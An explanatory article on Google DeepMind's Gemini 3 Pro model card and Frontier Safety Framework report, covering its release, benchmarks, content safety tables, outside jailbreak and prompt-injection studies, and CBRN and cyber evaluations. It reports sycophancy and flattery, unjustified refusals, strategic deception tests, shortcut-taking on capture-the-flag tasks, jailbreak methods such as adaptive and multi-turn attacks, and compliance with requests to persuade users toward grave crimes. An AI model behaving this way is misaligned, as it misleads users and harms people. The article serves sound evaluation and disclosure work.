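# The Gemini 3 Pro Model Card of November 2025 and Its Frontier Safety Report

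## How the model card was published and what it says the model can do

Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model that Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, released on 18 November 2025. It takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text. Two Google DeepMind safety documents accompanied the model: the eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which covers the model as a whole, and the roughly 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers only the risk of severe harm.

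A model card is a developer's short public document on a model's design, intended use, limits, test scores and safety results. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. The company published it in May 2024, revised it in February and September 2025, and applied the third version, from September, to Gemini 3 Pro. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. It also covers, on an exploratory basis, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

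Most of the framework is based on critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then define the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

An alert threshold is a test result, set below the CCL, that indicates a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which covers the successor model, calls this a "safety buffer". If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the CCL. This assumption depends on Google's estimate of how far a model can improve between rounds. If a model crosses the threshold, Google tests it more closely and may still find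 that it is below the CCL. This is why Google marked Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity result as both "alert threshold met" and "CCL not reached". If the evidence is inconclusive, the company records that it cannot rule out that the model is at the CCL, and chooses its mitigations accordingly.

Google had released the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this breached public commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

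### The early appearance

This time the card came out before the model. On 18 November 2025 the X user cheaty posted a screenshot of its benchmark table. According to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025), published in the hours before the launch, the user also linked to the PDF on Google's own storage server and to an archived copy. This was probably premature publication rather than a leak, as the press called it, since the file was at a public Google address, the same one that Google's later cards link to.

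Google then took the file down. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, a thread on the social network Bluesky, typed out the scores and noted that the address no longer worked. Kellogg found a copy in the Internet Archive about an hour later, and the thread covered the official launch roughly an hour after that. Other readers discussed the PDF in a thread that shares the card's title, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). One of them noticed that the file's internal title included the date 18 November and "v2", and took this as a sign that the model would be released that day. Several others were puzzled by "Google Antigravity", a coding product that Google had not yet announced, in the list of places where the model would be available.

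The order of events is more certain than the exact times. The only precise time for the early copy comes from a third-party mirror labelled "Nov 18, 13:16 CET", which is 7:16 a.m. in New York. The label may record when Google posted the file or when the mirror went up. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) describes an "early-morning leak", which fits either reading. That article and Android Authority's *Gemini 3 is here* (2025) are both timestamped 11:00 a.m. Eastern. By these times, the launch came a little under four hours after the time on the mirror's label. The card was official by the end of the day, when Willison (2025), in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, linked to it alongside Google's announcements.

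### What changed between the two versions

Comparing the early text of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) with the official version requires relying on that third party's mirror. The mirror could contain errors, but it is probably faithful because most of it matches the official card word for word.

The early copy has the same content safety figures and CCL verdicts as the version on Google's server in March 2026. The two versions differ in the wording around them.

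One difference concerns post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw data. In the early copy, Google DeepMind listed "vetted instruction tuning data", multimodal pairs of instructions and responses, and human-preference and tool-use data. The later version lists instruction tuning data of "different types", reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. It omits the word "vetted", which was a small claim about quality control. This may be routine editing, because the older sentences look like stock text. Google gave nearly the same ones to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which quotes them in its *Google Transparency Report*.

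Google also changed the card's row on harmful manipulation, which first stated that the model "did not near" the alert thresholds and later that it "does not reach" them. The first phrase implies some distance between the model and the thresholds, while the second would be true even of a model just below them. A copy of the FSF report from 19 November 2025 already has the second phrase, so Google was using it in that document by the day after launch. It is not known when Google changed the card.

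The later version also covers Deep Think, an optional mode in which the model spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. It reports that results in Deep Think mode were "consistent with" the original ones in both the content safety and frontier safety tests, but gives no separate figures for either. Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, by Pichai and the heads of Google DeepMind, announced that Deep Think would be delayed some weeks for extra safety evaluations. This makes it plausible that the Deep Think statements were added later, but does not show when. The March 2026 version still has "November, 2025" on its cover and has no list of changes, so a reader without the early copy would not know that the text had changed.

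### What Google disclosed about the model

Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned routing step sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. A developer can therefore make the model much larger without a proportional increase in the computation for each token.

The model accepts up to a million tokens of input and produces up to 64,000 (exactly 1,048,576 and 65,536, according to Google Cloud's product documentation page *Gemini 3 Pro*). Its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, ten months before release. Willison pointed out that the token limits and cutoff were unchanged from Gemini 2.5. Yet Google DeepMind wrote that the model is not "a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and readers on release day disagreed about whether that meant a new architecture or just a new training run.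 The company credits "developments to the model architecture" for part of the improvement but does not say what they were.

On training data the card has categories and no quantities. The model learned from public web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. By origin, the material came from:

- public datasets that anyone can download, and pages that crawlers collected
- data under commercial licences
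- data from users of Google's products, subject to the company's terms and to user controls
- data from Google's own operations and workforce
- synthetic data that AI systems generated

Google removed duplicates from the training data, filtered it for safety and quality, and followed robots.txt (the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website). It trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs.

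The card does not give the parameter count, the number of experts, the size of the dataset or any part of it, or the training compute. A section with "Sustainability" in its heading is positive about the efficiency of TPUs but gives no energy figure. Google introduced the card as having more essential information than its earlier ones, including information about the training dataset. The categories above are of some use, but an outsider could not use them to work out how large the model is or what share of its training data was user data. Stanford CRFM gave Google a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, because the answer it assessed described types of data and barely touched on methods. The card is somewhat better, since it mentions crawlers and licences. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made a similar complaint about the FSF report in *Gemini 3*, his analysis of both documents.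 He found the report "highly frustrating to read" because it withholds or obscures key information, but he did not believe that the model posed a frontier safety problem.

The section on known limitations is also thin. Google DeepMind mentions hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, and occasional slowness or timeouts. In the product documentation, Google Cloud also warned developers that the model can misread dense charts and tables, that Google did not prioritise audio understanding or image segmentation when designing it, and that it may guess when information is missing or prefer a satisfying answer to strict instructions. That last warning has some bearing on safety, and one would expect to find it in a model card.

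### Benchmark scores

Google compared the model with its predecessor and with two rivals, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The results below are a selection.

| Test | What it measures | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions, no tools | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual reasoning puzzles | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
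| GPQA Diamond | Scientific knowledge | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| MathArena Apex | Very hard contest mathematics | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics, no tools | 95.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Reasoning over images and text | 81.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Understanding of computer screens | 72.7% | 11.4% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of facts | 72.1% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
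| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 54.2% | 32.6% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair of real software | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Final worth of a simulated business | $5,478 | $574 | $3,839 | $1,473 |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Retrieval from long text | 77.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% | 61.6% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | Retrieval from very long text | 26.3% | 16.4% | not supported | not supported |

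Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row, but its lead over rival models varied widely. The other three models solved almost none of the MathArena Apex problems, so its score of 23.4% was a large advance. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored more than six times as high as its predecessor, while on AIME and MMMU-Pro it was a point or less ahead of GPT-5.1. The last two rows show that although the model can take in a million tokens of text, its ability to find the right passage at that length falls to about a third of what it is at shorter lengths.

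Gemini 3 Pro did not come first on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair 500 real software faults well enough to pass each project's own tests, Sonnet 4.5 led with 77.2%, and GPT-5.1 was a tenth of a point above Gemini 3 Pro. Some early readers took this as a sign that progress was stalling. Another reader in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* thread calculated that with 500 tasks and a pass rate of 77%, chance can move a score by about 3.7 points either way. Sonnet's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is only five tasks. Because all the models attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could separate them more sharply, but the card gives only the totals. The ranking also depends on who runs the test. *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts Gemini 3 Pro at 73% and Sonnet 4.5 at 71%.

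Kellogg noticed that OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 Pro, xAI's Grok and all Chinese models were missing from the comparison. The omission of GPT-5 Pro hardly matters, because Google included it in a chart at launch, where it scored 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and 15.8% on ARC-AGI-2, well behind Gemini 3 Pro on both. On Terminal-Bench, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex, running in the company's own coding tool, scored 57.8% on the public leaderboard, above Google's 54.2%. Google's figure came from a generic agent program called Terminus-2, so the gap reflects different tools as well as different models.

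Outside tests support this general picture. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both text and vision in tests by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a week later, and it beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.2 points on SWE-bench. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of 147 models at its release.

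It soon fell from that position, and by a later date in 2026 Epoch AI ranked it 55th of 240, with an index score of 153 against the leader's 173. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from Gemini 3 Pro's 31% to 95%. Epoch AI also estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The estimate was 3 hours 44 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 17 hours for the best model by then.

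### The documents after the model

Google withdrew the model within months. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would remove the preview version from the Gemini API, its main service for developers, on 9 March. A user in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) objected that this was less than the two weeks' notice Google promises. Google Cloud lists 26 March 2026 as the end date for its customers, a little over four months after release.

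The two documents stayed in use longer because Google based later ones on them. In December 2025 it released Gemini 3 Flash, a less capable model derived from Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training data, known limitations, safety policies and risks. It also has no frontier safety results of its own. Google reasoned that Flash was unlikely to reach a CCL because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none. This is sensible, but it assumes that a model that is weaker overall is weaker in each of the dangerous domains, and Google published no test of Flash that would confirm this.

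Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its own full frontier evaluation in February 2026, but again referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report for details of the model's evaluations and mitigations, and to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its architecture, data, limitations and risks.

Each Flash model card refers to an earlier card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card has a few lines on limitations and points to the 3.6 card for more. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card points to the 3.5 card, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card to the Gemini 3 Flash card, and that card to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which contains the November 2025 sentences about hallucinations and timeouts.

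The FSF report also remained in use as a reference after developers lost access to the model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed four versions of the framework, the newest from 17 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model listed under the heading for full evaluation results.

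## Content safety results and how to read them

The model card also has a section on content safety, which concerns harmful answers in everyday use. The severe harms that the Frontier Safety Framework covers have their own section. Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse material and exploitation
- hate speech, such as dehumanising members of protected groups
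- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

The company lists four kinds of evaluation. Staff ran automated and human evaluations during and after training to track the model's progress. Specialists from outside the development team did human red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Automated red teaming did the same on a larger scale, and ethics and safety reviews took place before release.

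Earlier cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), also described "assurance evaluations", in which outside evaluators kept their test prompts from the developers so that nobody could tune the model to them. The Gemini 3 Pro card does not mention these. Google may have merged them with human red teaming, since the child safety statement that used to appear under assurance evaluations now appears under human red teaming in nearly the same words.

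### The table of changes

Google published five content safety results, all from automated evaluations and all relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column below is an interpretation.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Change | Google's label | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Policy violations in answers to text | -10.4% | none | Better |
| Multilingual safety | Policy violations across several languages | +0.2% | non-egregious | Very slightly worse |
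| Image-to-text safety | Policy violations in answers to images | +3.1% | non-egregious | Worse |
| Tone | How objective the model's refusals sound | +7.9% | none | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | Handling of borderline prompts that it could safely answer | +3.7% | non-egregious | Worse |

The signs are confusing because a plus is an improvement in the tone row and a regression in the other four. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but the colors are lost in a black-and-white printout or a plain-text copy. Google explains in a footnote that a plus is an improvement for "tone and instruction following", but the table has no row for instruction following, so the note covers only one of the five rows.

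The rest of the explanation is in the Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card, where Google DeepMind wrote that a decrease in the safety rows means the model broke the rules less often. By that definition, text safety improved and the results in the other two safety rows got worse.

The refusals row is harder to interpret, but a plus almost certainly means more unjustified refusals. Google describes the row as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that a higher score is better, but the label "non-egregious" only makes sense for a loss. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro card puts that label on both safety rows with a plus and leaves it off the refusals row, which had changed by -0.08%. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports the same fault with the opposite sign, giving -9.9% for instruction following and explaining that the model sometimes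 refused harmless requests.

On this reading, Gemini 3 Pro got worse in three of the five rows. Google nonetheless says in its summary that the model outperforms its predecessor "across both safety and tone" and keeps unjustified refusals low. One can defend this by giving the most weight to the text row, where the change was largest, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the most important evaluation. But the summary looks like stock wording, because Google used the same sentence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose text and multilingual results were both slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro's.

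### What the percentages leave out

Google describes the figures as absolute changes, presumably percentage points, but does not give the underlying rates. A fall of 10.4 points could take the violation rate from 12% to 1.6%, removing 87% of violations, or from 40% to 29.6%, removing only 26%. Similarly, a rise of 3.1 points on images could take the rate from 1% to 4.1%, roughly quadrupling it, or from 30% to 33.1%, increasing it by about a tenth.

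Since a rate cannot fall below zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have broken the rules on at least 10.4% of the text prompts. This is probably much higher than its rate in ordinary use, because developers usually fill such tests with prompts likely to cause violations. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a table of results from a Stanford test suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on one set of harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests, but 0.65 on another, HarmBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 or more on both.

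Readers can't work out the missing rates from earlier cards either, because Google warns that it has since improved its evaluations and that the new figures are "not directly comparable" with those in previous cards. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was 16.3 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on text safety. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is smaller, at 10.4 points, but this doesn't show that it is less safe than Deep Think on text, since the tests changed in between. Google also doesn't give the number of prompts or a margin of error, and the multilingual change of 0.2 points could easily be noise.

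### The manual review

Google explains the "non-egregious" label by saying that automated results vary, so its staff review flagged answers for egregious or dangerous material. The reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Mowshowitz responded sarcastically, "I love a good stat listed only as getting worse," and called both the information and its presentation "importantly worse" than what Anthropic and OpenAI provide.

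The review is good practice, since automated graders make mistakes and an increase in trivial violations matters less than an increase in serious ones. But Google groups false positives, which are not violations, with non-egregious violations, which are real but which a reviewer considered minor. Google does not say how much of the losses each accounts for, how many answers its staff read, or what counts as egregious. False positives alone could explain a rise only if Gemini 3 Pro triggered more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the same grader presumably made mistakes about both models. A review of flagged answers also cannot find the violations that the grader missed.

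The increase in unjustified refusals disappointed Mowshowitz, who regards them as an old Gemini problem and suspects that Google is too risk-averse. Google was more open about this in the Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card, where it named over-refusal and tone as the model's main safety limitations and admitted that refusals could sound "preachy". The Gemini 3 Pro card has no such passage.

### Human red teaming and the admitted risks

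The human red teamers found content safety, including child safety, "similar or improved" compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also looked at more problems outside Google's strict policies than before and found no egregious concerns. Google does not report how many people took part, how long they worked or how often they succeeded.

The model also met the launch thresholds for child safety that Google's expert teams had set, but Google has not published the thresholds or the scores.

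Google admits two main risks. The first is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Google considers the model better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at resisting them but calls jailbreaks "still an open research problem". Mowshowitz noted that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, broke the model right away, "but that happens every time". The second risk is that the model's behaviour may get worse over a long conversation.

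### "Our most secure model yet"

In the launch post, Pichai and the heads of Google DeepMind called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet". They wrote that it was less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear) and more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page. They referred readers to the model card for more information, but the card has no figures for sycophancy or prompt injection.

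*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) provides some outside support for the claim about sycophancy. It tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to draw out agreement or praise, and scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. Without added instructions, the average fell from 2.64 for the Gemini 2.5 models to 2.01 for the Gemini 3 models. On demands for praise, it fell from 4.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The older Gemini 2.0 models averaged 1.90, so Gemini 3 mostly reversed the increase in sycophancy from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5.

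The main weakness of this study is that Gemini 3 Pro itself was the judge. It did not obviously favour its own generation, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, gave more lenient scores on average. But the human check is weak, because the five raters included Keough and three family members.

Keough also found that whether a model refused a request explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy scores. A model can decline a request and still flatter the user. A table of policy violations and refusals, like Google's, would not capture most of the variation in sycophancy.

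VentureBeat compared what developers disclose about prompt injection and listed Google as giving "relative improvements only" for Gemini 3. The best outside figures come from a rival, Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results from Gray Swan, a security firm. Gray Swan collected attacks from thousands of expert red teamers and selected those that worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 63% when the attacker had 100 attempts. The article gives rates "as high as 92 percent" for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, without separating the two. Google's claim was about its own earlier models, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that a company's most secure model can still be easy to attack.

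### Harmful requests and jailbreaks in outside tests

Several groups have tested how Gemini 3 Pro responds to harmful requests. Most did not also test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results show roughly how safe Gemini 3 Pro is but cannot confirm the changes in Google's table.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, compared five language models on harmful requests and questions that test for social bias. They removed the easiest prompts from three of their five test sets and used an open safety model to grade most of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were safe 88% of the time, second to GPT-5.2's at 92%. It also came second across 18 languages, with 67% against the top model's 77.5%, and third on prompts with images, with 83%. Google's own table shows that multilingual and image-to-text safety both declined, and these scores suggest that both had room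 to improve.

The results were much worse when the researchers tried to jailbreak the models. They applied 30 jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests, and only 41% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses were safe, compared with 54% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro withstood all 30 methods on just two of the 100 requests. Most of the successful attacks on Gemini and Grok either worked over several turns of conversation or hid the request in computer code, which fits the two risks that Google admits.

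*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports a far more favourable result. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 2.3% of direct requests and 3.5% of requests that used a jailbreak. With jailbreaks, the rate was 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45% for one DeepSeek model.

The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. The scores below are from *aiXamine* (2026), which lists the Google model only as "Gemini 3". Higher scores are safer. In PAIR, an attacking program revises its prompt after each failure, whereas the other two methods do not adapt to the model's answers.

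| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 70.4 |

Against fixed attacks, Gemini 3 was only a few points behind the others. Against an attacker that adapts, it failed most of the time.

The most worrying result comes from a test that used no jailbreak. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would follow instructions to persuade a user of something plainly harmful, on topics that included terrorism, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. Leading models refuse nearly all direct requests for help with a crime, but some will argue for committing one. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini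 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none.

The exact figure depends on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% at a low reasoning setting and about 25% at a high one. It was 75% when the researchers removed two sentences that described the exercise as research and urged the model to try hard. Even so, this is a rare direct comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it points in the opposite direction to Google's text safety row. It also makes the unpublished child safety thresholds matter more, because outsiders cannot tell whether they cover requests of this kind.

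Koetsier reported in *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* that Gemini 3 was the first model to get a perfect score on CARE, a narrow test by a co-founder of the company Rosebud of how models respond to people at risk of self-harm.

### Hendrycks's comparison and Mowshowitz's verdict

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), made the broadest criticism. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Hendrycks wrote that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on "jailbreaks, bioweapons assistance, overconfidence, deception, agentic harm". CAIS has a Risk Index that covers the same ground by averaging six tests:

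- willingness to answer virology questions with dangerous uses
- resistance to jailbreaks
- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- readiness to give false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, scoring 33.6 on a scale where 100 is the worst. Hendrycks's ranking depends on giving all six tests equal weight, and a reader who cares only about harmful answers might leave some out. The ranking agrees well with other jailbreak results, as Gemini also came behind GPT and Grok in the tests by Ma and colleagues and in *aiXamine*. But it does not match the results for plain harmful requests, where Ma and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro much safer than Grok 4.1 Fast, by 88% to 67%.

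Mowshowitz agreed with Hendrycks that Gemini 3 Pro was relatively unsafe in practical use, but mostly for a different reason. He thought the model was "seriously misaligned in many ways" because it pursued its training objectives too hard. He thought this led it to hallucinate, flatter users, distort facts to fit a story, and give users answers likely to win their approval instead of what they had asked for. He still called it an excellent model and was considering it for daily use. He did not think Google was wrong to release it, but he wanted the company to do better on alignment, safety and disclosure.

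## Tests for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks

Three of the severe risks in the FSF report involve people misusing Gemini 3 Pro: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. For each, Google compares what a person could do with the model to what they could do without generative AI. Google gives no numerical alert threshold for any of the three, and for CBRN and cyber it leaves the final decision to experts who review the results.

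### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

A model reaches the CBRN critical capability level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind drew the scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and does not publish them. It says its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

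| Test | Method | Result for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry, with the answers shuffled | Significant gains on laboratory tasks, no significant change on troubleshooting virology protocols |
| Open-ended questions | Evaluators examined answers to questions from many threat scenarios | Accurate, but with little that is not on the web and too little detail to act on |
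| Expert red teaming | Experts sought help with each stage of a scenario and compared it with an internet-only answer | Minimal uplift, mostly time saved |
| Outside tests, chemical and biological | Red teaming based on scenarios | Saved time for trained users, little or even negative value for less trained ones |
| Outside tests, radiological and nuclear | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four grades |

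Google ran the full set on a similar earlier version of the model and only limited checks on the final one.

The multiple-choice results are the weakest evidence about danger, since the questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. The verdict depends mostly on whether the model gave new information in the open-ended questions and red teaming. In the nuclear domain, Google found the answers generally accurate and actionable, but discounted them because they added little to what is already on the web. This is reasonable if the attacker would have found the same material anyway, but less so if the attacker would have given up first. Google does not report how much time the model saved.

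The outside testers' result also does not quite match the CCL. They found that the model helped people with technical training, but Google defines the CCL by an attacker's resources. Someone could meet both criteria, such as a trained scientist with little money.

The best evidence would come from watching people do laboratory work, because much of the skill involved is hard to write down. Google considered preliminary results from a randomised controlled trial of this kind, run by Panoplia Laboratories and coordinated and co-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The trial gave novices a biological threat scenario and compared those who had language models with those who had only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Google lists the trial among the evidence that shows no sufficient uplift, but gives no figures for it, not even the number of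 participants.

### The change in the CBRN threshold

Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, which the weaker Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached three months earlier. In August 2025, Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external experts red-team Deep Think, then asked them how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time it would save. They estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of these estimates and the model's general capabilities. Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had also reached the CCL, but later concluded from an unpublished analysis that it had not.

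Between the two assessments, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the definition of the CCL.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Low-resourced actors | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Kind of help | Significant assistance with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Uplift in reference scenarios |
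| Resulting danger | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Including medium-resourced actors broadens the CCL, but changing its criterion from ability to expected harm probably narrows it. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the probability that it happens, so it depends on how many people would try as well as on how capable they are. A model that doubled an attacker's chance of success would greatly increase ability, but it might add little expected harm if almost nobody tried.

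Google says it changed the method because the new one assesses real-world harm more directly, while the old one focused on capability in isolation. There is a good case for this, since Google had already noted in the Deep Think card that an attacker would also need restricted materials and specialised skills, and a test of what a model knows could overstate the danger. However, Google made the change soon after a model had triggered the alert, and the next major model did not trigger it.

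Google could have addressed this worry by assessing Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition or Deep Think under the new one, but it published neither result. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful than Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once, since the red teamers reported "minimal" instead of "substantial" uplift in places. But the two exercises probably used different scenarios, and Gemini 3 Pro scored notably higher than Deep Think on at least one laboratory benchmark, which covers DNA cloning. The new definition is defensible, but the November verdict is not evidence that the risk had fallen since August.

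Under the 2025 framework, a model that reaches no critical capability level (CCL) counts as an acceptable risk without a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that mitigations have reduced the risk enough. Google prepared a safety case for Deep Think, and an internal council reviewed it before launch.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the CBRN definition but adds a lower "tracked capability level" for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". This restores some of the sensitivity that the earlier revision may have removed. It also allows Google to update an alert threshold when a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable. That is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it makes publishing the thresholds more important.

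### Cyberattacks

A model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The previous definition required the model to cut the attacker's overall costs by a factor of ten or more. Google also dropped a separate CCL for cheap, largely automated attacks on poorly defended organisations.

Google DeepMind still considers costs in its analysis. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, and specialists estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. But Google no longer specifies how large a cost reduction would reach the CCL.

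The main test is a set of 50 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. They cover reconnaissance, building and using tools, and staying hidden. Google concentrated on the 12 hardest, which are at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly, so they counted both as a precaution. Without them, the score would be 9.

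These challenges mostly test single steps, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google had expected them to become too easy for models and commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate a whole attack. The model might have to scout a network, exploit one weakness, map the systems behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google therefore concluded that the model had met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but had not reached the CCL.

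#### What counts as solved

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 78% chance of solving the challenge (1 − 0.98^75). A score of 11 out of 12 is therefore compatible with a model that fails most of its attempts.

This rule is sensible for a safety test because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success, but it overstates the danger where failed attempts would alert the defender. It also makes the score of zero on the harder set more informative, though not conclusive. If Google also made 75 attempts at each of those challenges, a model with a success rate of up to about 4% on any one of them could plausibly have failed every attempt at it.

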